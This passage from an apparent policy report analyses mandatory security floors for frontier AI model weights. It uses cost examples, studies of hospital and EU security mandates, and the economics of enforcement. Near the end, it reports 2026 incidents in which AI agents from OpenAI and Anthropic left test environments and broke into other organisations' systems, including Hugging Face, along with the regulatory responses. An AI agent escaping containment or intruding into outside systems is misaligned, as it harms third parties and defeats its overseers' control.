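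### What a floor could still change

Supporters of a floor reply that it is meant for labs that are less careful than the leaders. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, listed twelve developers with published safety policies. A developer without one has made no comparable public commitment that outsiders could hold it to. Some labs with a policy may still be well below SL3.

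The same floor can affect two labs differently. Suppose it requires RAND's 262 controls, each costing $0.5 million a year. Lab A already has all of them, and Lab B has 162. Each lab also spends $4 million a year proving that it complies.

| Yearly figures | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Required controls already in place | 262 | 162 |
| Spending on those controls | $131 million | $81 million |
| Controls it must add | 0 | 100 |
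| Mandated increase | $0 | $50 million |
| Cost of proving compliance | $4 million | $4 million |

Lab A already meets the floor, so it pays $4 million for paperwork that doesn't make its weights any safer. Lab B falls short of the floor and must spend $50 million more on the required controls, though it might cut other security work to pay for them. The critics would be right if every lab were like A, but a study of the market leader alone would miss the effect on Lab B.

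A floor can also stop a lab from withdrawing protections later. Suppose Lab A falls behind a rival and wants to drop the 60 controls that slow its researchers most. Without a floor, it would save $30 million a year and its weights would be easier to steal. With the floor, it has to keep the controls, so it spends $30 million a year more than it otherwise would, even though its spending hasn't changed.

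Labs do weaken their promises. Stelling and colleagues found cases where companies had made commitments less strict or less specific without clear justification. GovAI worried that other labs would use Anthropic's new policy as an excuse to weaken their own, though it preferred honesty about constraints to promises a lab won't keep. A weaker promise doesn't prove that a lab has removed any protection. Still, a fixed minimum guards against backsliding better than the American state laws, which let labs rewrite their plans.

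The third reply is that a floor lets outsiders check what labs claim. Suppose an assessor finds that 20 of Lab A's 262 controls don't work, and repairing them costs $10 million. Without the assessment, the lab would not have known it needed to spend that money. The floor had seemed to overlap completely with existing practice only because everyone relied on the lab's own account.

Voluntary checks don't rule out such surprises. Anthropic's yearly outside review checks whether the company followed its procedures and expressly excludes whether the results were good. Its policy requires outside experts to review a risk report if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for a review, or if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information. These experts must know how to test models for dangerous capabilities, but the policy doesn't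 require expertise in information security.

In one respect, Anthropic has asked for stricter rules than New York and Illinois have adopted. Its June policy proposal (Anthropic, 2026) counts any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, while those states count it only if someone is hurt.

### Several governments and one audit

A lab that operates in several places may have to describe the same defences to several governments. OpenAI does much of this in one document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is both the framework that California requires and the public summary of the one that the EU's Code requires. OpenAI uses the same risk categories and type of model report for both, and plans to review the framework at least once a year. An American company is responsible for compliance in California, and an Irish company overseen by its own board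 is responsible for compliance in the EU.

Some duplication remains. OpenAI reserves its *Preparedness Framework* for practices that go beyond the law, and acknowledges that the two documents overlap. Anthropic likewise uses separate documents for legal requirements that its own policy doesn't cover. Writing these documents probably takes far less work than moving 150 engineers, but security staff must help keep them accurate.

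Sharing audits is harder than sharing documents because each regime has a different test for the same facts. Suppose an assessor checks who can reach the weights and finds that the lab reviewed their access in March and September. That finding could be used as evidence in a SOC 2 audit and for the EU Code's requirement to review access every six months. An Illinois auditor could also use it if the lab had promised such reviews in its plan. But the Illinois auditor would still have to decide whether the lab had followed its plan, while the EU's AI Office would have to decide whether the lab's security was adequate, so a lab could pass in Illinois and fail in the EU on the same evidence.

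Governments could therefore share the testing and keep the legal judgements separate. Suppose three governments each require 262 controls, 200 of which are identical. Three separate audits would involve 786 tests. If the governments accepted one another's results for the shared controls, they would need only 386. RAND's SL3 list and the SL5 draft both build on the same American catalogue of controls, which could make it easier to match requirements.

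Anthropic wants countries to harmonise their rules, including their standards of evidence, to avoid a race to the bottom. Harmonised rules would also reduce the number of assessors who see the details of a lab's defences. But if every government relied on the same test, a weakness that one assessor missed would go unnoticed everywhere.

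## What mandates did to security spending and breaches in other industries

Security laws have applied to frontier labs too briefly to show how they change the labs' spending. American hospitals and banks have had such laws since the early 2000s, and European companies in important sectors are subject to network-security rules. Companies rarely publish their security budgets, so researchers have mostly counted breaches and the security products that organisations use. None of the studies measured displacement directly, because that would require knowing what each organisation spent on security that the law did not cover. But they give some idea of what organisations buy when a law rewards one measure, and how much protection they get from it.

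The American studies cover two kinds of law. Federal rules for health care (HIPAA) and finance (the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act) require an organisation to write and follow a security plan that suits its size and risks. The AI laws of California, New York and Illinois work similarly. State breach-notification laws, beginning with California's in 2003, require an organisation to tell people when it has lost their personal data. Many of these laws waive the duty if the data was encrypted, so in practice they reward encryption in particular.

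### Hospitals that encrypted to avoid notification

Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, followed 4,325 American hospitals from 2005 to 2008. They learned from an annual survey whether each hospital used encryption, and took publicised data breaches from a volunteer-run database. In an average year, 1.9 per cent of the hospitals had a publicised breach.

The study used a difference between state breach-notification laws. Some states gave encrypted data a blanket exemption, even if the thief had also obtained the key. Others gave a narrower exemption or none. Some laws also did not cover hospitals, which provides a check because a blanket exemption should not matter to a hospital that has no duty to notify anyone.

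| State's notification law | Hospitals using encryption before the law | After the law | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers hospitals, blanket exemption for encrypted data | 38% | 52% | 13 |
| Covers hospitals, no blanket exemption | 50% | 54% | 4 |
| Leaves hospitals out, blanket exemption for encrypted data | 47% | 54% | 8 |
| Leaves hospitals out, no blanket exemption | 50% | 58% | 7 |

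The rises come from unrounded figures, so they don't always match the difference between the two columns. The exemption went with a much larger rise where the law covered hospitals, but made almost no difference where it left them out. Hospitals therefore seem to have adopted encryption to escape the duty to notify, while the duty alone did little. The states in the first row started from a lower level, so some of their hospitals may have been catching up.

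This is fairly direct evidence that notification laws raised investment, but only in encryption. The survey didn't cover how widely a hospital used encryption, and Miller and Tucker had no data on training, access controls or other security work. They therefore couldn't tell whether a hospital paid for encryption with new money or by cutting its training budget.

Unexpectedly, hospitals with encryption were 0.4 percentage points more likely to have a publicised breach in a given year than hospitals without it that had a similar size and similar computer systems. This could be because hospitals with more valuable data both encrypt more and lose more data. To rule this out, Miller and Tucker used the exemptions to isolate the encryption that the law had prompted. They estimated that this encryption raised the yearly risk by 1.5 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.0 to 1.9),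 an increase almost as large as the average risk.

In the simpler comparison, the increase came from lost equipment and fraud by insiders, and encryption had no clear effect on theft. Encryption can fail to protect stolen data. In Detroit in 2006, someone stole a laptop with the encrypted records of 28,400 patients from a nurse's car, and the nurse had kept the username and password with the computer.

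Miller and Tucker suggest that staff took less care of equipment they believed was safe, or that managers relaxed their controls on insiders. Lee, in a later account of the study, treats carelessness as the cause, but Miller and Tucker call that explanation speculation and had no data to test it. They also suggest that hospitals adopting encryption for legal reasons may apply it less thoroughly than hospitals that want to protect their patients' data. If so, a control that a lab adopts only to meet a mandatory minimum standard might protect less than the same control adopted voluntarily.

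The larger estimate holds only if the exemptions affected publicised breaches solely through encryption. Notification laws also make breaches public, so part of the increase could be due to better reporting. When Miller and Tucker removed 39 observations made public through official state databases, the estimate fell only to 1.2 points. A more serious limitation is that they counted data losses rather than harm to patients. A lost laptop is much less dangerous if nobody can read its data, so patients may have been safer even if hospitals lost more laptops.

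### What security chiefs did with their budgets

*The Efficacy of Cybersecurity Regulation* (Thaw, 2014) drew on interviews in 2008 and 2009 with the security chiefs of nine large organisations, including a bank-like financial services company, a telecommunications provider and several health care businesses. Without being asked about notification laws, five of the nine chiefs brought them up as an important influence on their work.

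One health care company had encrypted 40,000 laptops in a very short time. A health care security chief said the laws had reversed the direction of the team's work. The team had been building its own tools and skills to counter increasingly sophisticated network attacks, but then, the chief said, the investment "moved, essentially to crypto", with little thought about whether anyone used the data.

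This account, from someone who managed the work, is the closest evidence from these industries to displacement as the sceptics describe it. But it is only one person's account, and Thaw gives no budget figures. The chief didn't say whether the total budget had grown at the same time, so we can't calculate what share was displaced.

Encryption was also cheap. In *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, Kwon and Johnson (2014) used industry and analyst reports to estimate the cost of six kinds of security product. Encryption was the cheapest, at $24 per user over three years. Intrusion detection, which is meant to notice attackers inside a network, cost $354.50. At $24 each, encrypting 40,000 laptops would have cost just under $1 million, which a large company could probably find without cutting other security work. If encryption did displace defences against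 network attacks, the more likely reason is that the same people had to do both.

Other interviews suggest that enforcement can help a security team get more resources. After the Federal Trade Commission acted against the retailer TJX over poor security, the security chief of a large technology company could cite the case when defending good practices internally. The federal rules themselves were less useful. They required "reasonable" security, and Thaw found that security chiefs struggled to justify a larger budget because nobody had defined the term.

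Thaw also analysed 2,107 publicised breaches from 2000 to 2010. Hospitals, insurers, banks and similar organisations, which had to follow the federal rules before notification laws became common, accounted for 810 of them. The other 1,297 happened in industries without such rules. He compared the two groups from about the summer of 2008, by which time he assumes organisations knew of their duty to report and were complying. From then on, the number of breaches in the previously unregulated industries fell almost four times as fast as in health care and finance.

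Thaw interprets the slower fall as a sign that the federal rules had worked, because organisations that already had security plans had less room to improve. He concludes that plans and notification laws together may be up to four times as effective as notification laws alone. This would support a minimum standard that combines a lab's own plan with specific requirements.

The figures don't establish this, however, because they would look the same if the plans had achieved nothing and hospitals had responded less to the notification laws. The fall in health care and finance was also too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.12). And because Thaw compared numbers of breaches rather than percentage changes, the group with more breaches could more easily show a steep fall. He acknowledges that moving the starting date moderately changes the size of the gap, and that he had to assume both groups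 were equally keen to avoid breaches.

### Whether mandated security protects less

Kwon and Johnson studied what security investments achieved at 2,386 American hospitals over five years, and whether this changed when a law applied (Johnson 2013, *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*). They call an investment proactive if a hospital made it before a security failure, and reactive if it came afterwards. They used a hazard model, which estimates how a hospital's rate of failure changes with its investments and with the law.

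When the analysis measures investments in money, each extra unit of proactive investment was associated with a failure rate 4 per cent lower where no law applied, but only about 0.9 per cent lower where one did. Reactive investments had no clear effect in either case. Kwon and Johnson conclude that investments achieve more when hospitals make them voluntarily. Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)* suggests this is because hospitals under a mandate try to satisfy it instead of analysing the threats they face.

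If Kwon and Johnson's result for hospitals held for labs, a mandated increase of $30 million might buy less protection than $30 million a lab had chosen to spend. That wouldn't show that the mandate had displaced other spending, because the result concerns how much protection hospitals got from an investment, not how much they spent in total.

In the same analysis, the failure rate for a hospital with no measured investment was about 79 per cent lower where a law applied, which favours mandates. Perhaps the laws led hospitals to improve training or change their procedures, which a count of security products would miss. If so, additional products would have had fewer failures left to prevent, and the low return on extra investment would be a sign that the law had worked.

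A fall of 79 per cent is suspiciously large, though. Miller and Tucker studied an overlapping period, also using hospital data from the same industry association, and found no significant link between notification laws and publicised breaches. States that pass such laws may differ from other states in ways that neither analysis accounted for.

There are other reasons for caution. The law's estimated effect on the return on proactive investment is only borderline significant, at slightly less than twice its standard error. Kwon and Johnson also estimated spending by multiplying average prices by the products a hospital had and by its size, rather than using actual budgets. They corrected for the possibility that better-run hospitals are more likely to invest early, but this correction may not remove all of the difference between hospitals.

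Hospitals may also own security products without using them properly. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) studied American health care because the law requires a basic level of spending on information security in that industry. They argue that how much a hospital benefits from its security spending depends on whether it adopts security practices substantively or symbolically. A hospital that installs monitoring software but does not read the alerts may satisfy the law without stopping an intruder.

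Formally declaring compliance doesn't necessarily reduce breaches. In *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, Kwon and Johnson (2018) studied hospitals that attested to meeting federal criteria for using electronic records, and found no link between attestation and malicious breaches by insiders. These are only one kind of breach, but they are among those labs most need to prevent, and outside assessors have difficulty checking the measures against them.

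### European budgets under wider rules

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, surveys companies about their whole security budgets, which the American researchers couldn't observe. The companies are in sectors covered by the EU's network-security rules, which the NIS2 directive recently extended to more of the economy.

The median security budget doubled from €0.7 million in 2022 to €1.4 million in 2023, and security's share of IT budgets rose from 7.1 to 9 per cent, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The ENISA NIS Investments 2024 Report*. The median was little changed in the following edition, at €1.5 million, according to HaystackID's *ENISA 2025 NIS Investments Report*. That edition, ENISA's *NIS Investments 2025* (2025), is based on answers from 1,080 professionals, 83 per cent of them at large companies.

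ENISA has no comparison group of similar companies outside the rules, so its figures can't show whether NIS2 caused the doubling. Companies might also have been responding to more attacks, and the respondents may have come from larger companies than the year before. If the doubling were due to NIS2, it would be strong evidence that mandates add to private spending.

ENISA's *Navigating cybersecurity investments in the time of NIS 2*, a commentary on the 2024 edition of the survey, reports that the sectors new to the rules spent about as much on security as those already covered by the first directive. This is weak evidence that the first directive did not greatly increase spending, since the sectors it covered would probably have been ahead if it had. But the sectors differ in how much security they need, and the new ones may have started preparing early.

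Most organisations expected NIS2 to raise their security budgets, either once or permanently, but 34 per cent of small and medium-sized companies said they would be unable to ask for the extra money they needed. These companies have to break the rules, find a cheaper way to comply or take the money from something else. Spending on compliance is therefore most likely to displace other spending at companies with the tightest budgets.

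In 2024, 89 per cent of organisations thought they would need more security staff to comply. But a year later, ENISA found that security spending had stayed about the same and appeared to be going more towards technology and outside services than towards larger internal teams. Companies might spend this way because they prefer measures that an auditor can easily check. However, HaystackID attributes the pattern to a shortage of skilled people, and a company that can't hire engineers may buy a product or service even if it faces no audit.

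### How far the evidence applies to labs

Mitch and colleagues compared seven American regimes that enforce security standards, but too little public data existed to tell which produced the best security, so a government can't simply copy the most effective one. They found that regimes with underdeveloped requirements, checks or sanctions had more frequent gaps in the adoption of security measures. But the hospital studies show that adopting a measure doesn't necessarily stop attacks.

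Governments will also be unable to evaluate a floor for labs the way researchers evaluated laws for hospitals. With more than 4,000 hospitals, even a yearly breach rate of 1.9 per cent gives researchers about 80 breaches a year to analyse. Suppose that ten labs each have a 5 per cent chance of having their weights stolen in a given year, and that a floor would halve this risk. The chance of no thefts at any of the ten over four years is about 13 per cent without the floor and 36 per cent with it. Four years without a theft would therefore be only weak evidence that the floor works, even if every theft came to light. The real evidence would be weaker still, because thieves can copy weights without the lab noticing.

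The kinds of breach are different too. In Miller and Tucker's data, 42 per cent of medical breaches involved theft (mostly of computers), 36 per cent involved lost equipment and 20 per cent involved fraud. Only 2 per cent, or eight cases, involved hacking. Frontier weights take up terabytes, so they are unlikely to be lost with an employee's laptop, although a researcher's machine could hold a forgotten copy. These studies therefore provide almost no evidence on whether a mandate helps against a skilled remote attacker, and even less on whether it helps against a foreign intelligence service.

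The findings on insiders are more relevant to labs. Hospitals have to let staff read patients' records, and labs have to decrypt their weights to run their models, so encrypting stored data does little to stop someone who already has permission to use it. A minimum standard that required encryption but not access controls would leave labs exposed to the same kind of abuse that continued in hospitals.

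The number of breaches is also a weaker measure of success for labs than for hospitals. If a law halves the number of hospitals that lose similar amounts of data, it roughly halves the harm to patients. A minimum security standard for labs could stop nine out of ten attempts by criminals and still fail if a hostile state, the most dangerous thief, succeeded once. Even a well-established drop in hospital breaches would therefore not show that a similar rule protects weights.

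Labs' wealth makes some kinds of displacement less likely. They can ask for bigger budgets, which some small European companies can't, and Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security and related work without taking them from its security team. But Thaw's interviewees worked for large organisations, and one still described a shift towards a cheap product. Money alone doesn't protect a lab from this, because experienced security staff are scarce and managers may prefer tasks that the law clearly rewards.

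The strength of that reward depends on the law. Notification laws with a blanket exemption for encrypted data gave hospitals and companies a reason to concentrate on encryption. The EU's Code of Practice covers a much wider range of measures, including staff vetting and limits on access, so it gives labs less reason to favour a single control. A minimum standard that granted labs immunity for encrypting their weights would be much closer to the laws Miller and Tucker studied.

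The American state AI laws, which rely on labs' own plans, have more in common with HIPAA. The security chiefs in Thaw's study, who worked in health care and finance, liked the flexibility of such rules because it let them focus on the threats that mattered most to them. That favours plans when the people writing them want good security, but it is less reassuring about a lab whose managers want to spend as little as possible. Thaw's breach figures are too ambiguous to show how much plans achieved overall.

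Much of the American evidence is also old. Miller and Tucker's breach data end in 2008 and Thaw's in 2010, so they can't show how a mandate would work at a company that trains AI models in large data centres and uses AI agents for much of its own work. The behaviour of managers and staff has probably changed less than the technology. Evidence that organisations quickly adopt a measure when the law clearly rewards it should therefore apply better to AI labs than any estimate of how many breaches a law prevented.

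Better evidence would have to come from the labs. A regulator can't wait for enough thefts to compare, but it could have testers attack each lab before and after a floor takes effect, through routes the floor covers and routes it doesn't. Suppose the floor covers software but not staff. If the testers then succeeded less often through software and more often through staff, that would suggest displacement. If they succeeded less often through both, the floor might have led the lab to improve security beyond what the law required, though the lab might have improved anyway.

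## Why a standard may be enforced too little

A minimum standard changes what a lab spends on security only if the lab has a reason to comply. Some labs will comply because their managers think it right, or because customers and staff expect it. Others will compare the cost of complying with the expected penalty, which is the chance that a regulator finds and punishes a violation times the size of the punishment. If the expected penalty is lower, these labs will ignore the standard, and it will neither add to their security spending nor displace it.

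### What a lab expects to pay

A lab with a yearly turnover of €40 billion would face a maximum EU fine of 3 per cent, or €1.2 billion. If the lab thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of paying that fine in a given year, its expected penalty is €120 million. If it cared only about money, it would meet a standard that cost €100 million a year but ignore one that cost €2 billion. These costs are net of what the lab saves by losing less to theft.

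Catching more violations wouldn't make the lab meet the expensive standard, because paying the full fine every year would still be €800 million cheaper than complying. If the chance of punishment stayed at 10 per cent, the fine would have to exceed €20 billion, or half the lab's turnover.

A regulator could also make the lab pay the fine and then spend the €2 billion it had avoided spending. A lab punished for breaking the rule would then pay €3.2 billion in total, so complying would be cheaper if the chance of punishment were above 62.5 per cent. At 10 per cent, the lab would expect to lose only €320 million, so it would still ignore the standard.

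The same lab faces far smaller penalties under California's frontier AI law, which sets a maximum of $1 million per violation whatever the lab's turnover. With a 10 per cent chance of punishment, the expected penalty for one violation is $100,000. Even if punishment were certain, the penalty would not justify spending more than $1 million to avoid one violation. A court could count many violations, but at a 10 per cent chance of punishment the expected penalty would reach $100 million only if it counted 1,000.

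Besides being fined, a lab might lose customers or government contracts. Some laws also allow prison sentences for individuals, which an executive can't treat as a business expense. American health-privacy law, for example, allows them for the worst violations, according to Mitch and colleagues.

### When a stricter rule achieves less

Heyes, in *Making Things Stick*, a review of research on environmental rules, notes that enforcement costs money and is therefore usually incomplete. In *Optimal Standards with Incomplete Enforcement*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser advised an agency that expects incomplete enforcement to choose, in most circumstances, a less strict standard than it would if it could make everyone comply. Their model uses a lump-sum penalty, which is the same for small and large violations, as Jones (1989) explains in *Standard setting with incomplete enforcement revisited*.

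Suppose five labs each face a 20 per cent annual risk of theft and an expected penalty of €120 million for breaking the rule. A moderate standard would halve the risk, and a strict one would cut it to 5 per cent. The moderate standard would cost the labs €40, €50, €60, €70 and €80 million respectively, and the strict one €65, €110, €150, €200 and €300 million.

| Standard and fine | What the labs do | Expected thefts a year |
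|---|---|---|
| No standard | All keep their own level of security | 1.0 |
| Moderate, lump-sum fine | All five comply | 0.5 |
| Strict, lump-sum fine | Two comply and three ignore it | 0.7 |
| Strict, smaller fine for a smaller shortfall | One complies and four reach the moderate level | 0.45 |

With a lump-sum fine, the strict standard leads to more thefts than the moderate one. Three of the labs would rather risk the fine than comply with the strict standard, and they have no reason to comply partially because they would still risk the same fine.

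Jones shows that the advice to choose a weaker standard depends on how the penalty varies with a lab's level of security. In the last row of the table, a lab that ignores the strict standard still expects to pay 120 million, but one that reaches the moderate level expects to pay only 30 million. Under this penalty, every lab gains by improving its security, and the strict standard does slightly better than the moderate one.

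A government that can't yet enforce much might therefore get more protection from a minimum standard of SL3 than from one of SL5, unless it fines labs less for making partial progress. *Setting Standards for Credible Compliance and Law Enforcement*, another theoretical paper, finds that lawmakers can adjust the standard to make up for a penalty they can't change, and that the highest possible fines may do more harm than good if the standard is already well chosen.

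### Failures in other industries

A regulator has to inspect a lab and detect a violation before it can punish it. Suppose it inspects half of the labs each year, its tests catch 40 per cent of the violations at those labs, and it punishes half of the violations it catches. Each violation then has a 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10 per cent, chance of being punished that year. If any of the three rates falls to zero, so does the expected penalty. The American regimes that Mitch and colleagues studied had trouble at all three stages.

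In the electricity industry, the group overseeing reliability standards lacked the power to punish companies that didn't follow them. After a blackout in 1965 cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States, the US government recommended voluntary reliability measures. The industry group NERC oversaw them, but some companies did not fully follow its standards and NERC could not force them to. NERC asked Congress for help and gained the power to penalise companies in 2005, 40 years after the 1965 blackout and two years after the grid's largest.

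New powers did not guarantee strong rules. The industry group kept its role in writing the standards, and in 2019 Congress's auditors found that the standards still did not cover all cybersecurity best practices. A minimum security standard written by the labs could have the same weakness, even if a government enforced it.

A standard may be enforced too little because there are too few inspectors, as happened with the health-privacy law HIPAA. Between 2010 and 2023, the number of investigators enforcing it fell by 30 per cent, at one point to 60, while complaints and incidents rose substantially. The law covers more than a million health care providers, insurers and related organisations. If 60 investigators each examined ten organisations a year, each organisation would be inspected about once every 1,700 years. The investigators therefore relied on complaints, breach reports and a small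 number of random audits. In 2024 the health department's inspector general found that the audits were too narrow to assess how well organisations protected electronic health records.

A shortage of reviewers can also lead people to bypass the rules. When the US government fell behind on approving cloud services for its agencies, some agencies used services that had not been through the approval process. A lab that had to wait months for a regulator to approve a new data centre might be tempted to use it before then.

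The Defense Department's experience shows the risk of self-attestation, where a company signs a statement that it complies. The department at first accepted such statements from contractors who handled sensitive information. A 2019 audit by its inspector general found that the contractors in its sample did not consistently apply the required controls. Some lacked multifactor authentication, which RAND's scale for model weights places at SL1, the lowest level. The department now requires many contractors to pass an independent assessment before they can win contracts.

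Health regulators also relied on self-assessment at first, and discovered widespread non-compliance when they began to audit organisations that nobody had complained about. Small health care providers often lacked the expertise to assess their own risks, so they were not necessarily being dishonest. Frontier labs have that expertise, but their security staff may still believe that a control works when it doesn't. The EU's AI Office relies mainly on labs' own reports, so it would have trouble discovering such mistakes.

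An independent check is only as reliable as the tests it uses. Companies that handle payment cards use outside scanning tools to check their networks for weaknesses. Researchers found that some of these scanners did not consistently detect known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses sometimes received certificates of compliance. Scanners also can't detect a bribed employee. A bad test can be worse than no test if customers and managers trust the result.

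The rules for American chemical plants became outdated and then lapsed. More than 89 million people live or work within two miles of a plant that the rules were meant to protect. By 2020 the Department of Homeland Security had not reviewed or updated its cybersecurity guidance in more than ten years, and some operators considered it irrelevant. The legal authority for the programme expired in 2023, and the government still could not enforce the rules when Mitch and colleagues published their study in 2025. A minimum security standard for model weights could become outdated much faster, because labs change their hardware and working methods every year or two.

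The chemical rules were outcome-based, so officials had to judge whether each plant's plan was good enough. Mitch and colleagues note that such judgements are subjective and take a lot of work. A regulator can more easily prove that a lab skipped a measure named in a prescriptive standard than that its security was not "adequate", the word used in the EU's AI Act.

### Difficulties particular to AI

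A minimum security standard for model weights would cover only a few companies, so a regulator would not need many inspectors. But it would need specialists who understand both data-centre security and how labs train and run models. Before the European Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers in August 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). In a few months of the same year, Anthropic moved nearly four times as many engineers to security and related work as the office had working on AI safety.

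The 40 can call on outside help. A panel of independent scientists, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, advises the office, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports the Commission. But experts in AI safety may not know information security. Labs also compete for the few people who know both, and can usually pay them more.

Thefts of weights can go unnoticed, so it is risky to decide whom to inspect based on reported breaches, as the health regulators largely do. Suppose a lab has a 10 per cent risk of theft each year and would notice one theft in five. A regulator that waited for a report would hear of a theft there once in 50 years on average. A lab with worse monitoring would report even fewer thefts and appear safer.

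Governments may also hesitate to punish labs they depend on. In 2026 California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Anthropic also offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model, which can find security flaws. If ENISA came to rely on such models, the EU would have more to lose from a dispute with their developers.

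The EU also faces pressure from Washington. President Trump has accused it of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg warned in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* that investigating the two labs could increase tensions. Still, dependence doesn't always prevent enforcement, since California sued OpenAI despite the money the company brings the state.

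### How regulators have used their powers

The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, within weeks of gaining its enforcement powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. The first covered safety and security, including how companies protect their models from physical, human and AI-related risks. The Commission did not name the recipients, but they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The second covered copyright and training data and went to more than 30 companies, so that figure doesn't show how many labs were asked about their security.

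Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of the most capable models also had to answer questions about Article 55, which contains the duty to protect weights. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), some labs received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

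The Commission can fine a lab only if it has enough evidence to prove a violation, and requests for information are an early step in gathering it. A lab can be fined for a false or misleading answer, so its reply is somewhat more reliable than a voluntary statement. If the replies are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model, though that may reveal little about how the lab protects the weights. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who might know about a forgotten copy of the weights that the lab's report left out.

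In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had left test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. It received their replies on 24 November and had imposed no penalty by early December, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

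These cases raise a legal question that could affect weight security, although they do not concern stolen weights. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act applies only to models on the market, not to those still being tested. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's reply that the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. KultureGeek reports that Article 55 covers risks from developing a model, which supports the Commission's broader view.

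A lab's most valuable weights may belong to a model it hasn't released. If the lawyers are right, the AI Act might not require the lab to protect them. Under the official's interpretation, the Act might cover a stolen copy once someone used it in the EU, but that would be too late to prevent the theft. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the EU's Code of Practice, so they have at least agreed to follow its security measures.

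California has gone further against OpenAI, apparently under laws older than SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. The attorney general opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November, claiming that OpenAI had created a public nuisance and broken a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. News accounts of the suit do not mention SB 53.

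California's suit asks a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Those remedies could cost far more than SB 53's $1 million per violation, so a lab that considered only SB 53 would underestimate its expected penalty in California. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major lab has identified. The case also began with an attack that another company had noticed and disclosed, and the attorney general might never have a reason to sue over a theft of weights that went unnoticed or undisclosed.

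In September a watchdog group, the Midas Project, publicly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI had promised in its published framework to assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, but its reports on its new models contained no tiers. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53.

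The Midas Project could make this accusation by comparing public documents, but it could not have learned that way whether OpenAI encrypted its weights properly or kept track of every copy. Outside groups can help enforce publication duties at no cost to the state, but only someone with access to the lab can check weight security.

By early December 2026, no regulator was known to have fined a frontier lab for protecting its weights badly. The EU's powers were only four months old, and New York's and Illinois's duties on weights had not yet taken effect, so the absence of fines isn't yet evidence of weak enforcement. But it leaves labs with little evidence for estimating their chance of punishment.

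### Remedies and their costs

| Cause | Possible remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weak powers | Let the regulator inspect labs, fine them and order repairs | Years of legislation, and more damage if the rules are bad |
| Too few inspectors | Hire more, paid for by fees on labs | Higher costs for labs, including careful ones |
| Self-attestation | Require independent assessments | Fees and staff time, and more outsiders who know the defences |
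| Poor tests | Check assessors against systems with known flaws | Building realistic test systems and keeping them up to date |
| Outdated or lapsed rules | Review the rules on a fixed schedule and don't let the authority expire | Frequent changes for labs, and bad rules that are harder to end |
| Scarce experts | Pay market salaries or borrow specialists from industry | High pay, and borrowed staff who may favour their old employers |
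| Unnoticed thefts | Stage attacks on every lab, whatever it reports | Disrupted research, and testers who learn how to break in |
| Dependence on labs | Separate enforcement from the agencies that use the models, and buy from several labs | Duplicate contracts, and sometimes worse models |

Hiring would cost little compared with the security itself. If a government paid 40 specialists €250,000 each a year to supervise ten labs, it would spend €10 million, or €1 million per lab. Meeting the cheaper standard in the first example would cost a single lab €100 million. Finding 40 qualified people would be harder than paying them. Sharing specialists between governments would help, but a country might not want foreign officials to examine the defences of its leading labs.

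A regulator can also save inspectors' time by sending them where there are signs of trouble. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission collects performance data and reports of security problems from nuclear plants, then inspects the plants where problems are repeated or serious. A lab regulator could use signs that don't depend on discovering a theft, such as overdue repairs, unusual amounts of outgoing data, or a sudden rise in the number of people with access. It would still need some random inspections, because labs would learn which signs attract attention.

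Some violations call for help rather than punishment. The health department gives organisations templates and interactive tools for assessing their own risks, and auditors in several industries advise companies on how to apply general rules. Such help is cheap and useful when a lab wants to comply but has misunderstood a requirement. It does not deter a lab that has decided the fine is worth risking. Also, an inspector who has spent months advising a lab may be reluctant to report its failures.

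Fixing one cause completely may achieve less than partly fixing several. In the earlier example, the regulator inspected half of the labs, its tests caught 40 per cent of violations and it punished half of those it caught, so a violation had a 10 per cent chance of being punished. Inspecting every lab would raise that chance only to 20 per cent. Raising all three rates to 80 per cent would raise it to 51 per cent. The lab with a turnover of €40 billion would then expect to pay about €614 million instead of €120 million, which is still not enough to make it meet the €2 billion standard.

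## Why a standard may be enforced too much, and designs that guard against both errors

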